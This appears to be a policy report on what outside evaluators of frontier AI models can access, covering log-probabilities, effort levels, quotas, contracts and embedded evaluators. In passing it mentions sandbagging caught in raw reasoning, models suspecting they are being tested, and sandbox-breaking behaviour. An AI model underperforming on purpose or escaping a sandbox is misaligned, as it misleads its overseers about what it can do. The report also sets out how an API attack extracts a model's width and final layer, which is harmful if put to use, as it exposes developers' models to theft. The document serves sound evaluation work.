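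Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical consequences of learning this layer and no obvious way to reach the layers beneath it. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* goes slightly further, finding that the shape formed by the recovered hidden states can reveal a bottleneck one layer down, though not that layer's weights. Carlini and colleagues leave open whether extraction threatens developers more than distillation does. On the evidence so far, it threatens them much less, because distillation copies what a model can do, while extraction has revealed only a model's dimensions and a small part of its weights.

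### How OpenAI's interface changed

OpenAI used to return log-probabilities for text the customer had written as well as for text the model generated. Customers got the values for their own text by combining two settings, "logprobs", which requests the values, and "echo", which repeats the prompt in the reply. They could then score a submitted answer, which several of the methods for estimating rare behaviour require. In 2023 OpenAI stopped accepting the two settings together, although each still worked alone. Carlini and colleagues, one of whom worked at OpenAI, cite this change as an example of a common type of security defence. This suggests that OpenAI made the change for security reasons, but it isn't an official explanation.

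In early 2024, customers could still see the log-probabilities of the most likely tokens at each generated position. They could also apply a "logit bias", which raises or lowers the scores of up to 300 chosen tokens, for example to keep a model's answers within a fixed format. The attack on the five OpenAI models used both features. After Carlini and colleagues disclosed the attack privately, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. This is the clearest case of a developer restricting access to log-probabilities for a known reason.

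The details of the attack weaken the case for removing log-probabilities altogether. Every version that Carlini and colleagues describe for a real interface needs the logit bias. Some versions need no log-probabilities, although having them as well makes the attack about ten times cheaper. A developer could therefore block these attacks by removing the logit bias, while still returning log-probabilities for the top few tokens. Withholding only the log-probabilities would leave the model exposed. Carlini and colleagues also warn that unrestricted temperature and top-k settings might leak logits, which gives developers a possible security reason to restrict those controls too.

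OpenAI currently allows log-probabilities for the GPT-6 family only when reasoning is off. Concern about extraction doesn't easily explain this rule. The final layer is presumably the same in both modes, so log-probabilities from GPT-6.1 Terra would reveal as much about its width with reasoning off as with reasoning on. A wish to protect the reasoning models from distillation fits the rule better. An engineering reason would also fit, such as the cost of supporting a feature that few customers use with reasoning models. Both explanations are inferred from the pattern of the restriction.

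### Does the case hold for an evaluator under contract?

Some defences that fail against the public would work with an outside evaluator, who is identified, under contract and using only a few accounts. Public customers are anonymous, and some control thousands of accounts. Carlini and colleagues consider limiting the number of revealing requests, but object that the developer would have to track every customer and that attackers could spread their requests over many accounts. Neither is much of a problem with one identified evaluator.

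Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, think comprehensive legal agreements could plausibly deal with the extraction risk. They list providing access to logits among the easier steps developers could take in the short term. More tentatively, they suggest that developers might detect extraction automatically, because it requires a systematic pattern of requests.

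Developers can reasonably reply that a contract with an evaluator doesn't bind someone who steals the evaluator's password. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) describe evaluators who fall for phishing or store their login details carelessly, and a disgruntled contractor who leaks on purpose. They also think a hobby hacker could systematically query an evaluation interface, which matters if that interface returns more information than the public one.

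Honest evaluators can also pass on secrets. Charnock and colleagues warn that an organisation reviewing several developers might inadvertently carry knowledge from one to another. An employee who leaves an evaluator to work for a competitor might do the same, because they will still remember details such as the width of an unreleased model after deleting their files. A confidentiality agreement may let the developer claim damages, but it can't make the information secret again.

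At least one developer has had a serious leak after giving outsiders access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) describes how Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, after which the full model appeared on the file-sharing network BitTorrent. This is a poor comparison for log-probabilities, because Meta distributed the weights themselves, while a query interface returns only numbers about particular prompts. Developers also face the risk of leaks from their own staff. The paper mentions a former Google employee whom US prosecutors accused of stealing trade secrets about the company's AI data centres.

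Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of model theft through query access as medium, meaning it helps a thief but isn't the main route. They developed their ratings in workshops with evaluators, AI companies and security specialists, with support from Google, and call them indicative. The theft rating covers final answers, reasoning text and logits together, so it doesn't show how much log-probabilities add to the risk.

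Developers can only partly rely on evaluations being too small for distillation. A test with 100 answers to each of 100 tasks produces 10,000 answers, a fifteenth of the number of exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek. But if each answer is an agent's run of 100 steps, the test involves a million exchanges, far more than DeepSeek's total. The contract therefore has to restrict what the evaluator does with the data. Hurel and colleagues propose a strict ban on "distillation-style" logging during an evaluation. Such a ban would need careful wording, because evaluators have to record outputs to score them. Banning training on the records and setting a date for deleting them would make more sense.

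Distillation is a less convincing reason to refuse an evaluator log-probabilities if the developer already shares the model's reasoning. Charnock and colleagues place the raw text of a model's reasoning in AL1, their lowest access level, and log-probabilities in AL2. Yet leaked reasoning transcripts would probably help a distiller more than the log-probabilities of the answers, so a developer that shows an evaluator the reasoning has already accepted the larger risk. It could still withhold log-probabilities to prevent extraction, but this would mainly protect the model's width and final layer.

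### Arrangements between full access and none

Developers can reduce the risks without withholding log-probabilities completely. Each arrangement preserves different uses:

| Arrangement | What the evaluator can still do | What remains exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Top few tokens, without a logit bias | Check whether the model has changed; read the probabilities of multiple-choice options that appear in the list | Most of what a distiller wants |
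| Rounded values | Nearly everything, if the rounding is fine | Most of what a distiller wants, and perhaps the model's width |
| Scores for submitted answers only | Estimate the probability of rare outputs; track progress towards a known solution | The model's width, unless the developer limits the number of scores |
| Calculation on the developer's servers | Get more precise scores without seeing every probability | The evaluator's questions and methods |
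| Secure enclave | In principle, any agreed calculation | The model's architecture, in the one demonstration so far |

Rounding log-probabilities makes them only slightly less useful to an evaluator. Rounding each one to two decimal places changes it by at most 0.005, or about half a percent of the probability. Over a 200-token answer the errors partly cancel, so the total is typically off by about 0.04, or 4% of the answer's probability. That hardly matters for estimates that are often wrong by a factor of ten. But a student model can learn almost as well from rounded values as from exact ones, so rounding does little to protect the developer against distillation.

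Rounding or random noise can hide a model's width only if it is large enough to blur the pattern in the logits. Carlini and colleagues warn that noise may make the outputs less useful. An attacker can also average the noise away by repeating a request, unless the developer adds the same noise every time. As an alternative, they describe giving the final layer extra dimensions filled with noise too weak to affect the predictions noticeably. In their demonstration, this made GPT-2 Small's width appear to be 1,024 instead of 768. A developer could then return log-probabilities that are accurate enough for an evaluator but misleading about the model's size.

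Scoring submitted answers is the most useful of these options for estimating rare behaviour, and a simple limit would make it much safer. Finding a width of d requires values for more than d different tokens after each of more than d different prompts, so more than d² values in total, or about 17 million for a width of 4,096. An evaluator who scores 10,000 reference solutions needs only 10,000 totals. A limit of a million scores would be more than enough for legitimate work but too low to find even the width of ada, the smallest of the five OpenAI models. Because it is a round number, the limit also wouldn't reveal the width of the model it protects.

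Running the calculation on the developer's servers lets the developer return a score and keep the probabilities, but shifts the risk to the evaluator because the developer can read the test questions. It could use them in training, even by accident, or learn exactly what the evaluator is measuring. Bucknall and colleagues report that test makers already hesitate to send fully private questions through developers' interfaces, and that one proposed system requires the developer to inspect and approve all the evaluator's code. Monitoring requests for signs of extraction causes the same conflict, since the developer has to see them. Bucknall and colleagues suggest a neutral intermediary who could see both sides, but expect that developers may be reluctant to give up control.

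If the developer returns only an average over the whole test, the evaluator can't compare two models question by question, and log-probabilities reduce noise most in that comparison. Returning one probability per question would allow the comparison and still reveal very little about the model.

A secure enclave could protect both sides. It processes data in a sealed-off part of a computer, hidden from whoever operates the machine, so the developer wouldn't see the questions and the evaluator wouldn't see the weights. Tlaie and Farrell consider this the most promising way to keep such inputs private, but say it is unknown whether enclaves can handle models with billions of parameters. The demonstration that Bucknall and colleagues discuss was limited to running a benchmark, and it revealed the model's architecture to the evaluator, which is more than anyone has learned from log-probabilities.

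An enclave is probably more protection than the risk justifies if an evaluator needs only log-probabilities. A developer could give a named evaluator the log-probabilities of the top few tokens at each position, while disabling logit bias and limiting requests. OpenAI's public interface returned these log-probabilities in early 2024, and the published attacks on it would not have worked without logit bias.

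## What evaluators have received in practice

Evaluators without special terms get the same access as any paying customer. With the newest reasoning models, they can choose an effort level and cap the output, but they usually can't set the temperature. The table draws on OpenAI's guide to GPT-6 as of 25 November 2026, Anthropic's migration guide for Claude Opus 5 from 27 August, and Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash* from 2 September. A dash marks an unconfirmed entry.

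| Model | Can customers set the temperature? | Effort levels | Log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | No |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | Only with effort at none | none, low, medium, high, xhigh, max | Only with effort at none |
| Claude Opus 5 | No, any value but the default causes an error | low, medium, high, xhigh, max | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | No, the interface ignores the value | low, medium, high | – |

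Settings may differ on newer models, which include GPT-6.2 Astra and, according to Anthropic's *Migration guides*, Claude Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. OpenAI's guide also doesn't give how many alternative tokens Terra returns log-probabilities for. These limits don't apply to open-weight models such as OpenAI's GPT-OSS, because evaluators who run a copy on their own hardware can choose any temperature and read every probability.

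The availability of log-probabilities can change from one release to the next. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a customer reports getting them from GPT-5.1, although OpenAI hadn't announced the feature. Other GPT-5 models returned an error saying that reasoning models don't support them. An evaluator who used log-probabilities to track progress across the GPT-5 family would have had no data for some models.

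Two smaller restrictions rule out some alternative methods. Claude Opus 5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash reject requests in which the customer has written the start of the model's answer, so evaluators can't estimate how often a rare answer occurs by restarting from a promising half-finished one. Claude Opus 5 lets customers turn reasoning off only at high effort or below, so evaluators can't compare the model with and without reasoning at its top two effort levels. The model table in Anthropic's *Claude Opus 4.5* lists reasoning as always on for Claude Fable 5.

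### Quotas and safeguards

Public rate limits leave room for large evaluations, at least for established customers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists three usage tiers, which allow 1 million, 4 million and 40 million tokens a minute. An evaluator who ran ten attempts at each of 100 tasks, with the budget of 50 million tokens per attempt that AISI used in its cyber tests, would use up to 50 billion tokens. If all of them count towards the limit, the test would take about 35 days on the lowest tier, 9 days on the middle one and 21 hours on the highest.

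OpenAI automatically moves customers to higher usage tiers as they spend more, so a new evaluator with a short testing window would be the worst affected. Cost may be a bigger obstacle. Even if the model had already processed nearly all of those tokens, the test would cost about $50,000 at OpenAI's standard rate of $1 per million such tokens, or half that at its discounted rates.

The developer's safeguards can affect results more than any of the settings. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Fable 5.2 blocks penetration testing, exploit writing and most biology research. Anthropic answers blocked requests with an older model, Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity or Opus 5 for biology. A customer who ran a hacking test on Fable 5.2 at max effort would therefore get a score that partly measured Opus 4.8.

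Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model with looser safeguards, but customers generally have to pass a verification programme to use it. On Opus 5, replacing a refused answer is optional, so an evaluator can leave the feature off and count refusals separately. For the most dangerous capabilities, though, the public interface often doesn't let evaluators see what the model can do, however many settings it offers.

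### What special terms have added

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes what the company gave outside testers of GPT-5. They received early versions of the model and some of OpenAI's own test results, and OpenAI agreed not to retain their data where necessary. Organisations testing cybersecurity and biology used the model with and without its safeguards, and several others could read its raw reasoning. OpenAI says this reasoning helped testers find cases of sandbagging. The post doesn't mention temperature, effort levels, the number of attempts or log-probabilities.

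OpenAI may still have granted some of these. The post includes excerpts from its contracts, and one of them treats "the terms and conditions of this Agreement" as confidential. If the contract specifies an effort level or a token allowance, the evaluator can't publish it without OpenAI's permission. Another excerpt requires written approval before an evaluator publishes research based on the work. A third exempts non-commercial research to the extent that its results come from the publicly available version, so an evaluator could freely report a test that any customer could repeat, but would need permission to report results from a private setting.

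ARC Prize has used at least one setting that OpenAI doesn't sell, the reasoning effort level "none" for GPT-6 Astra. Testing at this level helps show how much reasoning contributes to the score, though it is unlikely to show the model's full capability. Other GPT-6 models can return log-probabilities at "none", so OpenAI might need little extra engineering to return them for Astra.

The precedents Charnock and colleagues cite for giving evaluators log-probabilities date from 2022 and 2023. A more recent case could be confidential, so the public record can't establish whether evaluators of current models receive log-probabilities.

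Access to raw reasoning has become easier to document. In the pilot described in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each let METR use their most capable internal models and read the models' full chains of thought. The assessment ran for four weeks, about the minimum of 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues propose.

This access goes well beyond what OpenAI and Anthropic give customers, since both hide the raw reasoning. It is also becoming more useful. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 were more likely than any other recent Claude model to express suspicion that they were being tested. An evaluator who sees only the answers might miss that suspicion and mistake deliberate underperformance for a lack of ability.

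AISI has also been able to run long tests, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt for Claude Mythos Preview. More recently, AISI, METR and Frontier Design tested the model behind Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 before its release.

Evaluators, rather than developers, set some of the limits in outside tests, and they can set them too low. Anthropic advises customers who run Opus 5 at xhigh or max effort to start with at least 64,000 tokens for the reasoning and answer together. That is four times the reasoning cap that McFadyen and colleagues chose for each model call, though they tested other models, so their cap wasn't necessarily a mistake.

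Developers also influence how many attempts evaluators can make through the funding and free model use they provide. OpenAI offers its outside assessors payment, free use of the model or both, and says payment never depends on the results. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but its *Featured Research* says companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI have provided access and tokens. An evaluator who relies on donated tokens can draw only as many samples as the donation covers. The published report should therefore state the size of the donation, even if the developer attached no other conditions.

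### What developers report about their own tests

Developers' own results are easier to repeat when they are published with the settings used. Anthropic and OpenAI both state the number of attempts per task (k) for some of their dangerous capability tests. But product pages and news articles can leave out such details when they cite results from a technical report.

Google's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash compares the model with 3.7 Flash on seven tests without giving the effort level or number of attempts for any of them. On Terminal-bench, the score rose from 81.6% to 90.8%. The guide says 3.8 Flash uses more tokens, so some of the gain may come from longer reasoning. A customer could run both models at low, medium and high effort, but if the scores differed from Google's, the customer couldn't tell whether the settings or the test software caused the difference.

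A comparison can also give the effort level for only one model. Newsbricks' *Claude Fable 5.2 & Mythos 5.2 Launches With Major AI Upgrade* reports that Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% on the coding test FrontierCode 2.0 at xhigh effort, but it gives no effort level for Opus 5.5 (45.5%) or GPT-6 Astra (42.8%). The 3.6-point gap between the two Claude models could mean that Fable is better at coding, or only that it reasoned for longer.

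The number of attempts can matter just as much on a large test. In Anthropic's CVE Rediscovery test, which covers 1,829 previously published software vulnerabilities, Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% and Opus 5.5, with its safeguards disabled, found 81.3%. The difference of about 150 vulnerabilities is much too large to be chance. But Opus would match Mythos's score if it had a second attempt and found 44% of the vulnerabilities it missed the first time. Readers therefore need to know that both models had the same number of attempts. Most outsiders couldn't repeat the comparison, because they would need access to Mythos and to a version of Opus that isn't on general sale.

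Temperature is simpler to report for a model whose public interface allows only one value. If the developer used that value too, one sentence saying so is enough. But the developer's staff may be able to choose other values internally, and a customer couldn't reproduce a score obtained that way.

The reporting requirements that OpenAI's playbook proposes for reasoning settings and budgets would fix most of the problems above. They should also include temperature and any top-p or similar cut-off, if only to record that the evaluator couldn't choose them. Reports should also name the model beside each token budget. Anthropic says Claude models from Opus 4.7 onwards may need up to 35% more tokens than earlier ones for the same text, so an unchanged budget could hold about a quarter less.

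A reporting standard also has to work alongside contracts such as OpenAI's, which give the company a say over what evaluators publish about an unreleased model. METR partly addresses redactions by stating in its report on the four developers that they removed nothing important to its conclusions except where noted.

Evaluators could similarly state that the developer restricted these settings and whether the restrictions affected their conclusions. Readers would then know whether to treat a low score as a lower bound, even if the exact settings stayed secret.

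### When the developer runs the test

A developer that won't give an evaluator access to a setting can instead run the evaluator's tasks itself, at max effort or at several temperatures, and return the results. It can also share records of its own tests, or just state that its internal results agree with the evaluator's.

| Arrangement | What it can establish | What the evaluator can't verify |
|---|---|---|
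| The developer runs the evaluator's tasks at the evaluator's settings | How the model performs at settings that the evaluator can't use | That the developer used those settings and returned every run |
| The developer shares records of its own tests | Whether successes were genuine and why failed runs ended | That the records are complete; how the model would perform at other settings |
| The developer states that its results agree | That the developer has made a claim for which others can hold it responsible | Nearly everything else, unless the developer also gives its settings and number of attempts |

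A developer can change a result by returning only some of the runs, even if nobody alters a transcript. Suppose a model solves a task 20% of the time. A single batch of 20 attempts has about a 7% chance of containing at most one success. If the developer runs five batches and returns the worst, the chance rises to 30%. The evaluator can reduce this risk by fixing the number of attempts in advance and asking for the complete log of requests, including the tokens used in each. Token counts also help show whether the model ran at the agreed effort level.

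The developer also has to see the tasks, which is a serious drawback if the test depends on private questions and a minor one if the tasks are public or the evaluator doesn't plan to reuse them.

How much it means for an evaluator's results to agree with the developer's depends on how both ran their tests. If an evaluator sees 20 failures in a row, the 95% upper bound on the model's true success rate is still 14%. Another 200 failures in the developer's tests would lower that bound to 1.4%, provided the developer used the same settings. The two sets can't be combined this way if the evaluator tested at max effort and the developer at medium. If both used a token cap too low for the task, their results would agree because the model would fail both sets of tests however capable it was.

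Outside experts can sometimes review a developer's method without repeating the test. OpenAI arranged such a review when it tested how dangerous its open-weight gpt-oss models could become if an attacker fine-tuned them. Over several weeks, it gave reviewers the details of its training method and transcripts from its tests. OpenAI changed the method in response to some of their recommendations and explained why it rejected others.

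OpenAI argues that few outside organisations have the equipment for such large experiments, which is a fair reason to prefer a review. Because the weights are public, a well-funded outsider could still repeat the work later. An outsider would need further access to do the same for a closed model.

Reviewers may also reject the developer's conclusion. In its original review, METR (2026) found that Anthropic's report didn't adequately support the claim that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development.

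Much of the evidence was private, including internal tests of AI research ability and a survey of how staff used the models. METR saw some of this evidence through other work with Anthropic and tried to mark where its conclusions relied on it. METR didn't assess whether Anthropic was right to leave the material out of the report. A review of this kind can find gaps in an argument, but it can't measure how the model would have performed with more attempts or longer reasoning.

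### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR had much more access in its next review of the same subject. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that from 12 August to 29 October 2026, Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing power, results from unreleased models, and interviews with staff. METR had nearly three times the 20 business days that Charnock and colleagues propose. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* reports that METR's access had limits, but that Anthropic shared much more than METR expected.

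The review concerned how quickly Anthropic's models were improving. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's own capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR's overall range was 1.3 to 3 times. METR warned that the index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement.

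An outsider can contribute without running the tests, as this example shows. Anthropic's technical report for Claude Haiku 5.5 had put the acceleration at 1.7 times. METR's figure was higher because it included newer, unreleased models, which required access to internal scores.

The scores still came from Anthropic. If a developer had tested older models at high effort and newer ones at max effort, part of the apparent acceleration would come from the change in settings. A reviewer can rule this out only by checking the settings behind each score or by rerunning some of the older models.

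Readers outside the company can check even less. Infobae reports that Anthropic could redact non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful, on the grounds that it might help other developers move faster. METR acknowledged that the public has to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

### The embedded evaluators

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, and OpenAI promised to do the same. In principle, this could solve many of the problems with developer-run tests, because an evaluator with a staff account can look up the effort level in the logs, count the discarded runs and question the engineer who chose the temperature.

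Anthropic has since put the idea into practice. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, citing TechCrunch, says that the researchers received company laptops, office space and internal tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic has three levels of outside evaluator, and METR is so far the only one at the top:

- **Lower level:** organisations such as the biosafety nonprofit SecureBio carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.
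- **Middle level:** evaluators receive more information and can publish without approval.
- **Top level:** evaluators have access close to that of employees, and Anthropic has given up its right to block what they publish.

METR's researchers may be able to set the temperature, choose any effort level and see log-probabilities if Anthropic's risk assessment teams can. The published descriptions focus on access to information. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* says that embedded evaluators would be able to observe training, speak with staff and examine how Anthropic builds and deploys its models. This access doesn't guarantee computing power for the evaluators' own tests. An evaluator who can read every log but lacks the computing power to run another thousand attempts can check the developer's result but not improve on it.

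The publication terms for METR's embedded researchers look better than those for its review of Anthropic's progress. Anthropic can ask for only a few kinds of information to be removed, including customer data, legally privileged material and details of a model's architecture, and METR can say publicly whether it thinks a removal is justified. The earlier review began in August, before Amodei made his proposal, which may explain why Anthropic could redact so much more.

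The exception for architecture could cover some log-probability data, since enough of it reveals a model's width. The exception shouldn't prevent METR from publishing an average score calculated from log-probabilities, or from stating a test's temperature and effort level.

The same scheme may include a less independent evaluator. Tom's Guide reports that Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Anthropic will pay for the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. This conflict of interest matters even if Accenture can use every setting, because Accenture also decides how hard to look for a dangerous result.

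OpenAI's arrangements were less settled in October, when the company said it was "actively finalizing contracts with third-party safety assessors" and would give details within weeks, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*. OpenAI had already let outsiders test some internal systems. METR reports that one of its employees and one from the research organisation Redwood Research spent three weeks looking for weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring of its own AI agents, and found several new ones.

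In the same month, OpenAI dismissed three employees, saying they had violated its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. Whatever the reason, staff who fear for their jobs may be less willing to talk to evaluators. That could weaken the arrangement, because evaluators may depend on staff to tell them about an unadvertised effort level, a larger token budget or unfavourable results.
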